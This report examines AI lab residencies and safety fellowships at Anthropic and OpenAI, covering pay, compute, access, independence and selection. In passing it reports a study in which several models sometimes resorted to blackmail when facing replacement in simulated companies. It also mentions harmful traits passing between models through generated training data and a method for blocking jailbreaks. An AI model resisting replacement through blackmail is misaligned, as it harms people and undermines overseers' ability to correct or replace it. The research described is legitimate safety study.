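# Residencies at frontier AI labs as a route into safety research: what they offer, who they select, and how they affect independence

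## What lab residencies are and how they came to include safety research

A residency at an AI lab is a paid, fixed-term research placement for people who are not yet established in the lab's field. Participants usually work full-time on a research project for six weeks to a year, with the lab's researchers as mentors. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all run such programmes, inconsistently calling them residencies, fellowships or scholars programmes. The early programmes trained people in AI research of every kind. Since December 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have also opened programmes specifically for AI safety, which give physicists, software engineers and others who have never published a paper on AI a way into that field.

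Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from these models. It includes alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train a modern model on huge amounts of data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and the training can give it traits that nobody chose. In one project that Anthropic describes, participants in its safety fellowship used a model with a preference for owls to generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model developed the same preference. Harmful traits spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when both models shared the same base model.

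Safety research also includes evaluation, which measures what AI systems can do and how they behave, especially where this bears on risk. Other Anthropic fellows placed 16 frontier models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and access sensitive information. Models from several labs sometimes resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Alignment and evaluation research overlap. On the *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic's Alignment Science team describes its field as steering and controlling future AI systems and also evaluating the risks they pose.

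### What separates a residency from an internship, a degree, a grant or a job

Residencies most resemble internships, but the people who do them tend to have different backgrounds. An intern is typically a student partway through a degree in the subject, while a resident has often finished an education, or a whole first career, in something else. Meta AI (2022) did not let residents combine its one-year programme with university study. OpenAI tells applicants that its Residency is not an internship and that residents who perform well get full-time offers as soon as the six months end. Such offers do little to distinguish the two, since many companies also hire their interns.

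A conversion is a participant's move into a permanent job at the lab that ran the programme. Labs differ in how firmly they advertise this possibility. In its advertisement for the 2026 round, reposted by Opportunity Desk (2025), OpenAI said only that it may consider some residents for permanent roles, depending on performance and business needs.

Unlike a doctorate, which takes several years, a residency doesn't lead to a degree, though a successful one ends in a paper. Some people do a residency before a doctorate. Meta AI designed its programme largely for recent graduates who wanted more preparation before applying for a PhD, and several of its 2022 residents went on to start one.

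A research grant supplies money or equipment without a place in a research group. For example, Anthropic gave a doctoral student six months of Claude credits for a project on clinical decision-making (WashU, 2026). Google's PhD Fellowships are grants too, despite the name. *Meet the 2026 Google PhD Fellows* (Yeh, 2026) reports that the company's charitable arm provided $13 million for 148 researchers, which comes to an average of about $88,000 each.

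An ordinary job has no end date, and the employer mostly pays for skills the person already has. Residencies can overlap with ordinary jobs, because some residents are employees. In an embedded programme, participants are paid staff of the lab and work inside its research teams. The OpenAI Residency is the clearest example. In an external programme, the lab funds and mentors participants but does not employ them, and they mostly use public models and tools. A separate host organisation may handle applications, workspace or support, as the Berkeley nonprofit Constellation does for OpenAI's Safety Fellowship. Pay, benefits and access to models depend on the type of programme.

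A programme's name doesn't show whether it is a research residency at a lab. Anthropic plans to teach 1,000 "fellows" to use its models and place them at American nonprofits for a year (*Introducing Claude Corps*, 2026), but this isn't research. Anthropic also has a 12-week "residency" for engineers at its customers and partners, and aims to train 10,000 of them by the end of 2027 (Millward, 2026, *Anthropic Invests $100M Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency*). MATS is an independent programme that pairs newcomers to safety research with experienced mentors, including Anthropic researchers. It closely resembles a lab residency, but no lab runs it, so it makes a useful comparison.

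### What a newcomer gets from a lab

Research on large AI models is expensive and hard to learn from papers alone. Experiments can need many specialised chips running for days. The most capable models belong to the companies that built them, and outsiders can usually use them only through a public interface that hides their inner workings. People who do this research every day hold much of the practical knowledge, such as which experiments are worth running and why a training run has failed.

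Former participants tend to mention the same benefits. Jonathan Ward, who went through two of OpenAI's early programmes, told OpenAI that a mentor, the company's infrastructure and the community around him helped him "acquire a research taste" and reach interesting questions faster. Isabelle Hu, a Meta resident, valued doing research at a much larger scale than a university allows. The companies chose these testimonials for their recruitment pages, so they show what participants hope to get but are poor evidence of how well the programmes work on average.

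Not every programme gives access to internal systems. OpenAI offers its safety fellows mentors, computing support and credits for its models, but not this access (OpenAI, 2026). A fellow can study how a model responds to questions but may be unable to inspect unreleased models or the company's own monitoring.

Labs take on residents partly to find talent and partly to save money. OpenAI's *Residency 2026* describes the programme as a "talent discovery engine". Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025) called residents a bargain compared with what labs pay to lure established researchers from each other.

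### From general training to safety

Google announced its Brain Residency in October 2015. It was named after Google Brain, the company's team for deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on data. The first 27 residents (Google, 2018) arrived in June 2016 for 12 months. They included recent bachelor's graduates, people with doctorates in fields from physics to neuroscience, and people with years of industry experience (Dean and Phillips, 2017, *Google Brain Residency Program*). Google later renamed the programme the AI Residency and spread the 2018 class across teams in its offices around the world. By November 2019, the programme had nearly 100 residents in nine locations and was about to extend the maximum stay to 18 months (Meckley, 2019, *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program*).

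None of this was a safety programme, though some residents did work that a safety researcher would recognise as safety work. One project from the 2017 class helped robots learn without entering states they could not get out of. Safety was one topic among many, alongside translation, healthcare and generating fonts.

OpenAI took a similar path on a smaller scale. It merged its two earlier programmes, Scholars and Fellows, into the OpenAI Residency, whose first six-month cohort was due to start in April 2022. OpenAI said the change shifted the focus from a taught curriculum to work on teams' active projects. Residents would be salaried employees, with one track for software engineers and another for researchers from fields such as mathematics, physics and neuroscience. In the preceding three years, OpenAI had hired more than 20 full-time employees through its mentorship programmes, about one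 in six of its technical staff.

That is a striking share for a company to recruit this way, but it is much weaker evidence of what the training achieved. People who win a place may already be stronger or more determined than those who don't, a selection effect that is easy to mistake for a result of the programme. Some of those 20 might also have ended up at OpenAI without the programme.

Here too, a general program could lead to safety research. Ward was due to return to OpenAI in 2022 as a researcher on its Alignment team. Anthropic's first residency, which is easy to confuse with the one it opened in 2026, was also general. In *Resident*, an undated advertisement for placements of 6 to 12 months, the company asked applicants to care about making AI safe, but the training it offered was in machine learning.

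In December 2024, Anthropic announced a pilot fellowship solely for AI safety research. It planned to take 10 to 15 people for six months, starting in March 2025, and to match them with its researchers but not employ them. The fellowship grew out of about a dozen projects that Anthropic's staff had completed with outside collaborators over the previous year. The company had concluded that capable engineers and scientists often wanted to move into safety research but did not know how. It hoped that every fellow would finish as first or joint first author of a paper.

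The programme began as a pilot. By autumn 2026 more than 200 people had taken part, by Anthropic's count, and the standard placement had shrunk to four months. Anthropic's Alignment Science team is one of the larger safety teams in the industry, and in a job advertisement for someone to lead the programme, Anthropic wrote that this and similar schemes had recently produced most of the team's papers and new hires.

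The program had also stopped being only about safety. For the cohort due to start in January 2027, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), and economics and policy. The figure of 200 can't be taken as a count of new safety researchers, because it may well include people whose work had little to do with preventing harm.

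OpenAI followed on April 6, 2026 with its Safety Fellowship, a pilot for external researchers that runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Its topics include safety evaluation, robustness, ethics, privacy and the oversight of AI agents, and OpenAI invited social scientists and cybersecurity specialists as well as programmers. The older OpenAI Residency continues, with no particular safety focus.

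In autumn 2026 Anthropic added a Residency for senior people from outside AI: professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and staff-level (very senior) engineers. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months, and the application deadline is November 22. Anthropic argues that as AI models improve, the scarce skill in research is increasingly the ability to set an agenda and judge what is worth doing, and that senior people from other sciences often have it already. The company presents the round as a route into making AI safe, but Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), a job-board copy of the British advertisement, also lists teams working on machine learning systems and reinforcement learning.

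Whether a programme counts as a safety residency therefore depends on its projects, and sometimes on the individual track. The word "evaluation" is especially ambiguous. Anthropic has also opened fellowships for scientists and for scholars in fields such as philosophy and law, who will write tests of how well Claude reasons in their subjects. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports that the datasets and evaluation methods from an earlier pilot of more than 20 scientists are now used in Claude's training. Such work makes a model more capable and may have safety uses, but it is not evaluation in the sense of measuring risk.

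Meta AI was inviting applications for a 2023 cohort in October 2022, but as of late 2026 it is unclear whether its residency still exists. It is also unclear whether Google's residency continued after 2019, or whether Google DeepMind or Microsoft has an equivalent. For now, comparing current safety residencies mostly means comparing Anthropic's with OpenAI's.

### Independence, and why outsiders matter

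A frontier lab that judges its own model has a stake in the result, because it has spent heavily on training and earns money from release. It also controls most of the evidence anyone would need to dispute its judgment. Governments, customers and the public need some people who understand these systems well and have no such stake.

In November 2026, OpenAI named four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and publication. These are sensible concerns because the field is small, and the people best equipped to assess a lab have quite often worked in one or hope to.

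Residencies increase the number of people who can do serious safety research, including people who later work elsewhere. But many of those people learned the trade from a company they may one day need to criticise. How much this matters depends on how independent they remain, that is, how free they are to choose their own research questions, publish unwelcome findings, and criticise a lab without personal repercussions.

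A resident can have one part of independence without the others. Anthropic's fellows aim to publish their work, but they choose among projects that Anthropic mentors pitch, on questions that fit the company's research priorities. A fellow could therefore publish every result without ever studying a question that didn't interest the lab. Being expected to produce a paper also doesn't guarantee the right to publish whatever it finds. Freedom to criticise is the hardest part to observe, because a former participant might keep quiet for fear of losing a job offer, a reference or access to models, and would have little reason to tell anyone.

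OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship as support for "independent" research while supplying the mentors, the stipend and the computing budget. Fellows can still be independent in some respects, since someone who never joins the staff may feel freer to speak than an employee would. But they may still depend on OpenAI for their next round of funding.

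## Employment status, pay, computing power and access to models

A participant's independence depends partly on who employs them and which models they can run. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one embedded programme and one external programme open to newcomers to AI safety. The table compares their terms as of late 2026. "Not stated" means the lab's announcement or advertisement did not mention the point. API credits are prepaid use of a lab's models through its API, the interface that any outside programmer can pay to use.

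| | OpenAI Residency | Anthropic Residency | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Embedded | Embedded | External | External |
| Length | Six months | Six weeks, three months or six months | Four months | Just under five months |
| Legal status | Full-time employee | Paid Anthropic staff | Not Anthropic staff; employed through a third party in 2025 | "External"; employer not stated |
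| Pay | About $18,300 a month | $350,000 to $500,000 a year, pro rata | $3,850 a week in the US | Monthly stipend, amount not stated |
| Compute budget | Not stated | Unclear | About $15,000 a month | "Compute support", amount not stated |
| Model access | Works inside a research team; details not stated | Frontier models | Mostly public models and tools | API credits, no internal systems |
| Workplace | San Francisco, partly from home | Unclear; at least one advertisement is for Britain | Shared workspaces in Berkeley and London in 2025 | Constellation in Berkeley, or remote |
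| Visa rules | Not stated; help with relocation | Unclear | Not stated | Left to the application form |

The OpenAI Residency's terms come from the company's advertisement for 2026, as reposted by Ogar (2025) in *Call for Applications*. The stipend figure for Anthropic's fellows may be out of date, because Anthropic now sends applicants to a separate job advertisement for the current amount.

### Who employs the participant

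OpenAI hires its residents as ordinary employees for six months. Fortune reported in 2025 that they got full benefits and that OpenAI paid for their move to San Francisco.

Anthropic's fellowship pilot, announced in 2024, offered a stipend and access to benefits, but not a job at the company. By August 2025, Anthropic was advertising the fellowship as a job with a "third-party talent partner", with possible benefits through an employer of record. An employer of record formally employs someone and handles the payroll, tax and insurance, while a different organisation directs the work. The benefits included medical, dental and vision insurance and a retirement plan. Most people of working age in the United States get health insurance through a job, so a stipend alone would be unattractive to an engineer with children. Anthropic may have changed the arrangement since August 2025.

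OpenAI promised a stipend for its Safety Fellowship and put the details of compensation and benefits in the application form. Applications closed on May 3, 2026.

A fellow who isn't employed by the lab has some formal distance from it. The lab can't reassign them to another project as it could an employee, and they have no colleagues or product launch to protect. But they still depend on the lab for money and mentoring, so their employment status is weak evidence that they are independent.

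The bigger practical difference is access to the lab's systems. Labs have reasons to keep external participants out, such as security and trade secrets, but access doesn't strictly require employment. The outside organisations that OpenAI chose to assess its models in November 2026 are not part of its staff either. A lab could offer individual fellows similar access under contract, but it would have to vet and supervise each of them, which is a lot of work for someone who leaves after four or five months.

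Some fellows also work on contract at the lab itself. According to Business Today, Anthropic's STEM and Conceptual Reasoning fellows, who will write tests and training material for Claude from January 2027, get four-month fixed-term contracts with standard benefits and work at the San Francisco headquarters by default.

### Pay

External programmes can pay almost as much as residencies. Anthropic's fellows receive $3,850 a week, which would come to $200,200 over a full year. That is about 9% less than the annualised $219,600 that OpenAI's residents earn, before counting any difference in benefits. OpenAI's figure is nearly 5% more than the $210,000 that Fortune reported in 2025. In Anthropic's pilot, the stipend was $2,100 a week, or $109,200 a year, about half of what OpenAI was paying its residents in 2025.

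Annual figures overstate what people receive from short placements. A participant in Anthropic's Fellows Program receives $200,200 only if Anthropic extends their place to a full year. Someone who leaves a permanent job for a four-month fellowship receives about $65,000 and then has to find another position.

Anthropic's STEM and Conceptual Reasoning fellows will earn between $100,000 and $167,000, at least 50% more than a safety fellow's stipend for a placement of the same length. Part of the gap is probably seniority, since the STEM fellowship requires a PhD and several years of experience, and the safety fellowship doesn't. But seniority can't explain all of it, because the Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship has the same pay range and is open to people still finishing a PhD, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law*. Anthropic may also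 pay more because material from the STEM pilot already goes into Claude's training, while safety fellows are supposed to produce papers that anybody can read, including its competitors.

### The direct cost of a place

The published figures are enough for a rough estimate of what the lab spends on each participant. Four months is about 17 weeks.

| Programme | Pay | Compute | Known direct cost |
|---|---|---|---|
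| OpenAI Residency | 6 × $18,300 = $109,800 | No figure | $109,800 |
| Anthropic Residency, six weeks | 6/52 × $350,000 to $500,000 = about $40,000 to $58,000 | No figure | About $40,000 to $58,000 |
| Anthropic Residency, three months | 3/12 × $350,000 to $500,000 = $87,500 to $125,000 | No figure | $87,500 to $125,000 |
| Anthropic Residency, six months | 6/12 × $350,000 to $500,000 = $175,000 to $250,000 | No figure | $175,000 to $250,000 |
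| Anthropic Fellows Program | 17 × $3,850 = $65,450 | 4 × $15,000 = $60,000 | $125,450 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | No figure | No figure | Cannot be calculated |

An Anthropic fellow therefore costs roughly $125,000, almost half of which is computing. The $109,800 for an OpenAI resident excludes computing, so the two figures don't show that the fellowship is more expensive. A resident who runs experiments on the company's own chips could easily use computing worth more than their salary.

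The Fellows Program costs about the same per person as it did at the start. In the pilot, each fellow cost $114,600, made up of $54,600 in pay (26 weeks at $2,100) and $60,000 in research costs (six months at about $10,000). Anthropic has since cut two months from the placement and raised the monthly rates, so a fellow now earns somewhat more for less time. The research total is still $60,000, but it may pay for more than it did, because the original budget also had to cover human data, such as paying people to write or rate examples. Anthropic described that original budget as an average per fellow, so one person with an expensive experiment could presumably have used money that others didn't need.

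If each of the first 200 participants cost between $115,000 and $125,000, Anthropic has spent about $23 million to $25 million on their stipends and research. That is a large sum for a training scheme but a small one for a frontier lab. Fortune described reports that Meta had tried to recruit OpenAI's top staff with signing bonuses of more than $100 million, each enough to pay the direct costs of about 800 fellows.

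These sums exclude payroll taxes and benefits for embedded participants, and any fees the lab pays to whoever employs and houses external ones. The largest omission is probably the mentors' time. If a researcher on $500,000 a year (the top of the range for Anthropic's residents) spent a tenth of their working time on one fellow for four months, that would add about $17,000. The sums overstate the cost of computing if fellows spend part of their budget on the lab's own models, because providing those models costs the lab less than the list price.

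### What the money and the access allow

How much computing power $15,000 a month buys depends on the price of chips, which changes constantly. If a high-end AI chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the budget buys 6,000 chip-hours, enough to run about eight chips, or one well-equipped server, continuously for a month. A fellow can use that to adapt an existing model of modest size or run many tests on one, but it is far too little to train a frontier model from scratch.

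Publicly sold access to models is enough for many safety questions. In the blackmail experiment, Anthropic's fellows needed to send text to 16 models and read the replies. Being inside a lab wouldn't have helped much, because Anthropic employees have no special access to Google's or OpenAI's models. A study that compares labs has to rely mostly on the access they sell to everyone.

Another advantage of working with public models is that anyone with the prompts and some credit to run the model can check a published result by repeating the test. If the company later updates or withdraws the model, the result may be impossible to reproduce.

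Open-weight models avoid that problem. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and some developers publish them so that anyone can download the model, examine its internals and train it further. Anthropic's fellows have used this access to trace some of the internal steps a model takes to produce its output. They published the method and the code so that other researchers can diagram these steps in supported models, change a value partway through the computation and see how the output changes. Researchers can't do this through an API that returns only text. The drawback is that a mechanism found in an open model may not exist in a more capable private one, and usually only the private model's owner can check.

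Some questions can't be answered without internal access. A fellow can show that a released model resorts to blackmail under pressure, but would struggle to find out when the tendency first appeared. To find out, they would need copies of the model saved at different points in training, the training data, and the scores used to reward some answers over others. A few open projects publish these materials for much weaker models. Fellows with only public access also can't test a model before its release, when a bad result could still prevent it.

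The usage rules for public models can also get in the way of research. OpenAI lists "high-severity misuse domains" among its fellowship's priorities. A fellow testing whether a model would help with a dangerous project has to send it the sort of request that a lab's filters are meant to block. OpenAI offers API credits and "other resources as appropriate", which might include an exemption from these rules, but the company doesn't promise one in its announcement.

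Embedded participants can, in principle, avoid most of these problems, because they can ask the person who ran the training what went wrong and may get to look at the logs. In return, they give up some control over their work and some ability to demonstrate their results to outsiders. In an advertisement for its earlier residency, Anthropic described its approach as "big science", with the whole company working as one team on a few large projects. A resident in such a team may learn more than a fellow with a small project of their own, but their contribution is harder to identify afterwards. If the result depends on an unreleased model, readers also have to rely on the lab's account of it.

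Labs can still adopt work done externally. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The method uses only a handful of examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Anthropic says it became a key component of its ASL3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections for its more dangerous models. A fellow can therefore improve a system without internal access, but checking how well the lab has implemented the idea would normally require it.

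Anthropic's fellows use "mostly" public models and tools, so some may get more access than others, perhaps because a mentor can run an experiment for them on an internal model and pass on the results. It is unclear how often this happens. If it is common, the external and embedded programmes differ less than they appear to in the table.

### Constellation and the place of work

OpenAI leaves much of the practical side of its Safety Fellowship to Constellation, a nonprofit that, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, supports AI safety research. Constellation provides desks in Berkeley, where OpenAI's fellows can work next to people from other fellowships. OpenAI also directs questions about applications to a Constellation address, which suggests that the nonprofit handles at least some of the administration.

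Anthropic's external programme divides responsibilities in a similar way. In 2025 the company offered shared workspaces in Berkeley and London, while its talent partner formally employed the participants. It is unclear whether Constellation was that partner.

Using an outside host saves the lab from having to find room and passes for people who aren't supposed to see its internal work. The arrangement may also be one of the better features of an external programme for the fellow. Someone at a shared workspace is more likely than a resident at OpenAI, who mostly mixes with OpenAI staff, to hear what other organisations are working on, which of them are hiring, and what people there think of the lab that pays the stipend. This helps independence modestly, but it would help less if the host depended heavily on the labs for income, since the host would then have reasons not to annoy them.

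OpenAI's fellows may also work remotely. This suits people who can't move to California for five months, but remote fellows miss most of what a shared workspace offers, and the programme has little else to replace it.

Visa rules can exclude some applicants. Anthropic won't sponsor visas for its STEM and Conceptual Reasoning fellowships, so applicants must already have the right to work full-time in the United States or obtain it on their own. The company expects to make its last offers by November 20, 2026 for a start on January 12, which leaves about seven weeks. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship left a similar gap, with answers promised by July 25 for a start on September 14. The US government normally allots H-1B visas, the main type for skilled workers, by lottery each spring for jobs that begin in October. A short placement with seven weeks' notice hardly fits that schedule, even when the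 lab is willing to help. Remote work might solve the problem for some of OpenAI's fellows, depending on which countries the company accepts.

### Confidentiality, ownership and publication

For a programme meant to support independent research, the most important contract terms are whether participants may talk about what they learn, who owns the code and data they produce, and whether the lab can read a paper before publication or stop it from being published. OpenAI doesn't address any of these in its announcement of the Safety Fellowship or its advertisement for the Residency, and Anthropic doesn't address them in its latest announcement of the Fellows Program. The contract for Anthropic's Residency doesn't appear to be public either.

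Anthropic's published *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026) covers consultants who provide services to the company under a separate statement of work. There is no sign that it applies to fellows, who had a separate employer in 2025, so their terms may be different.

Embedded participants almost certainly have to keep secrets, as would any employee with access to unreleased models. The need for secrecy is less obvious for external fellows, who mostly use public tools. But they also talk every week or so to researchers who know about unreleased work and will accidentally reveal some details. A confidentiality clause could cover only those technical details, or it could cover everything a fellow learns during the placement, including a mentor's private view that the lab's safety testing is inadequate.

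Who owns a resident's work depends partly on their legal status. Under US copyright law, an employer normally owns what its employees write as part of their job, while an independent contractor normally keeps the rights unless a written agreement transfers them. As an employee, an OpenAI resident can therefore expect OpenAI to own their code. If a fellow is employed by a third party, that employer may have agreed to transfer the rights to the lab, so the fellow can't tell from the general rule who owns the work. If the lab owns the code and data, the fellow may need its permission to continue the project elsewhere.

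Some review before publication is reasonable. Anthropic's fellows built AI agents that found flaws worth $4.6 million in blockchain smart contracts (programs that move money automatically), along with two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Publishing the details before anyone could fix them would have helped thieves. A lab could handle such cases by asking for a fixed delay, on security grounds alone. Applicants can't tell from the public material whether they would be agreeing to that or to a much broader right to veto any paper for any reason.

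OpenAI requires its fellows to produce "a substantial research output", such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, and mentions work relevant to the wider research community, but it doesn't say that the output must be published. Most of Anthropic's fellows have published something, so that company's terms can't be preventing publication in general. This is weak reassurance about the cases that matter most for independence, because outsiders couldn't distinguish a damaging paper that a lab had blocked from a project that hadn't worked.

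The legitimate reasons for keeping an individual's contract private don't apply to a standard template. OpenAI has already set out protocols on publication for its outside assessors. If it did the same for its fellows, applicants could see what they were agreeing to before they gave up another job.

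## Who applies and who is chosen

Few applicants are accepted. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) repeats an estimate from a roadmap on the forum LessWrong that the Anthropic Fellows Program accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications. That would mean roughly 32 places, which is plausible for one round of a programme that has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. But the figure is third-hand, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish the number of applicants to its programmes or their sex, nationality or education.

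The best substitute is the independent fellowship MATS, which attracts some of the same applicants. MATS (2026) is a set of 31 short analyses of five cohorts, dated May 10, 2026. The analyses have no named author and are published outside MATS's main website, and MATS doesn't seem to have published the same figures anywhere else. They use internal records such as mentors' ratings, so they probably come from within the organisation. They need some care because the text occasionally contradicts the tables. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 (5.5%) received offers.

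### Who hears of a programme

Anthropic posted its first call for fellows in December 2024 on LessWrong, a site whose regular users worried about AI long before most of the public had heard of it. The fellowship also appears as *AI Safety Fellow* on a jobs and opportunities board for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI risk as a priority. Most readers of either site already know the argument that AI could be dangerous.

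Anthropic designed the pilot of its fellowship mainly for mid-career professionals, but by September 2026 USC Viterbi, an engineering school, was recommending the fellowship to students about to graduate. Students who hear about it from a careers office may know little about AI safety and see it mainly as a way into a famous company.

Openings in OpenAI's Residency have been harder to find. In *AI Researcher residency at OpenAI*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user shares a LinkedIn announcement that applications are open, and another can't find the opening on LinkedIn or the careers page. OpenAI was opening places and hiring on a rolling basis at the time, which favours people who check often or know someone inside.

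Who applies may affect the make-up of a cohort more than any later stage does. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that women were 24% of the applicants who gave their gender for cohort 7 and 31% for cohort 10 (summer 2026). Women passed selection at a higher rate than men in two of the four cohorts and at a lower rate in the other two, and the gap never exceeded three percentage points. So most MATS fellows are men largely because most applicants are. However, the 2026 figures leave out more than a third of applicants.

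Programs that drop formal requirements still attract highly qualified applicants. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that the share of applicants with a doctorate rose from 20% to 28% between cohorts 6 and 9, while the share whose highest degree was a bachelor's fell from 44% to 35%. Its text nevertheless describes a trend towards applicants with fewer credentials. The 2026 figures add up to only 75%, so they can't resolve the discrepancy. An applicant without a PhD may be eligible but still have to compete with many people who have one.

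### Who has the time and the right to work

Applying takes a lot of unpaid work. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending about 60 hours on applications to seven independent programmes, including 22 hours on MATS, and received three offers. Later applications took less time because MATS shares its coding test and references with Astra, a fellowship that Constellation runs in Berkeley. A student can find 60 hours more easily than an engineer with children and a full-time job, who would also have to leave that job if accepted.

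Work permission requirements exclude some people before anyone reads their applications. In January 2026, Anthropic required fellows to live in the United States, Britain or Canada during the programme and have permission to work there, and it did not sponsor visas. OpenAI promised immigration support to "talent globally" when it advertised its 2023 Residency, but not when it advertised the 2026 round.

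### Who wants to work with a lab

The labs' published criteria have a good deal in common, except for Anthropic's new Residency.

| Programme | Whom the lab seeks | Stated requirements | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | People with a strong technical background who can carry out research; no PhD, papers or machine-learning experience needed | Fluent Python, full-time availability, references | Application and reference check; technical assessments and interviews; research discussion |
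| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Researchers, engineers and practitioners, including social scientists and privacy specialists | References | Not stated |
| OpenAI Residency | Fast learners from other fields, including self-taught engineers | Excellent programming, advanced mathematics, ability to run complex projects alone, openness to a full-time role | Several technical assessments over several weeks |
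| Anthropic Residency | Professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies, staff-level engineers | Seniority; other requirements unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI has broadened the range of backgrounds it looks for in residents. In 2023 it wanted research residents with a record of achievement in another scientific field. For 2026, it wrote that it valued "trajectory over any particular archetype", and its examples included hackers, founders and Olympiad competitors. This probably helps younger applicants, since two years of rapid progress look more like a trajectory than 20 years of solid work do. Anthropic's Residency instead recruits what Larkin calls "established technical leaders".

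Anthropic has also come to prefer fellows who might want a job there. In 2024 it looked for people excited about doing safety research full-time after the fellowship, but didn't specify where. By January 2026 it wanted people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". OpenAI says its residents should be open to being considered for a full-time role there, but it set no such condition when it announced the Safety Fellowship.

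Anthropic words this as a preference, not a requirement. It encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every criterion, and advertises that many fellows go on to other organisations. But an applicant who intends to return to a university, or to join a group that assesses labs, has a reason not to mention it.

The labs look for somewhat different motives too. Anthropic wants fellows who are motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from AI. OpenAI's Residency is for people who are "obsessed with AI" and preferably motivated to discover breakthroughs and their benefits. According to Fortune, Jackie Hehir, who manages the Residency, described its residents as people who aren't seeking PhDs in machine learning and don't work for other AI labs, but are "really passionate about the space". Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could honestly meet Anthropic's criterion but would struggle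 to meet OpenAI's.

### Who passes the tests

Constellation handles fellows' applications and interviews for Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes its technical assessments in detail, but yeedrag's account of Astra may give some idea of Anthropic's, since Constellation is involved in both programs.

Astra's applicants for experimental research took a coding test and then a five-hour research assessment, in which they received a topic, came up with hypotheses, ran experiments and prepared a 30-minute presentation. One applicant, yeedrag, also wrote essays for two organisations that supply mentors and had a half-hour interview with a Google DeepMind researcher. The interview began with a programming problem and about seven minutes to solve it. yeedrag didn't finish, explained the solution aloud, and then stumbled over a research proposal from their own application, but still received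 an offer.

MATS uses an AI model for much of its early selection work. In summer 2026 the model screened out applicants who clearly fell short, then graded the rest on fixed criteria. For experimental research, MATS based half of the combined score on research skills, 35% on technical skills and 15% on soft skills. The top-scoring applicants, about 600 people, could then apply to individual mentors.

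This scoring put outsiders at a disadvantage. MATS multiplied the research-skills score by 0.85 if an applicant's experience was in an adjacent area and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. Research skills made up half of the total score, so a distinguished researcher from a distant field could lose a fifth of the maximum total. Anthropic and OpenAI say that they welcome newcomers, but they could discount unfamiliar experience in the same way without applicants knowing.

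Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run one of MATS's groups, which makes some of the labs' own testing visible. According to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, the two labs reviewed all of the roughly 600 remaining applicants for experimental research and sent about 100 of them a five-hour research-engineering exercise. Of the 87 who completed it, six got offers. Those six averaged 31.8 points, compared with 22.2 for the 80 whom the labs turned down after the exercise.

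The labs were therefore choosing about 1% of a group that had already outperformed most applicants. MATS's combined score barely predicted who would do well on their exercise. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only 87 people, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.26, but the result suggests that two sensible selection processes can disagree a lot about the same people.

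### Whether a test can predict good research

MATS has also checked whether its CodeSignal coding test predicts who later does well. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores with admission decisions, then compares the scores of those admitted with their mentors' ratings.

The analysis uses AUC ("area under the curve") to measure how well the test separates admitted applicants from rejected ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. A test that does no better than a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5, and a test that separates the groups perfectly has an AUC of 1.

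| MATS cohort | Applicants with a test score | AUC for admission | Fellows with a test score and a mentor's rating | Correlation between test and rating | Variation in ratings explained by the whole application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 | 8% |
| 8 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 | 26% |

An admitted applicant outscored a rejected one on the coding test 70 to 78% of the time, but admitted applicants with higher scores were not rated better afterwards. MATS calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

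That may be the right decision, but these figures don't show that coding ability is unimportant. MATS has mentors' ratings only for the people it admitted, who are much more alike than the applicants were. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. For example, height matters a great deal in basketball, but it predicts performance much less well among professionals because nearly all of them are tall.

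A small invented example shows how far this can go. There are 16 applicants, one for every combination of coding and research-judgement scores, each from 1 to 4. Each point for coding adds one point to the mentor's eventual rating, and each point for judgement adds two. The programme admits the three applicants whose two scores add up to at least 7. The table gives the rating each applicant would receive if admitted.

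| | Judgement 1 | Judgement 2 | Judgement 3 | Judgement 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Coding 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Coding 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 (admitted) |
| Coding 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 (admitted) | 12 (admitted) |

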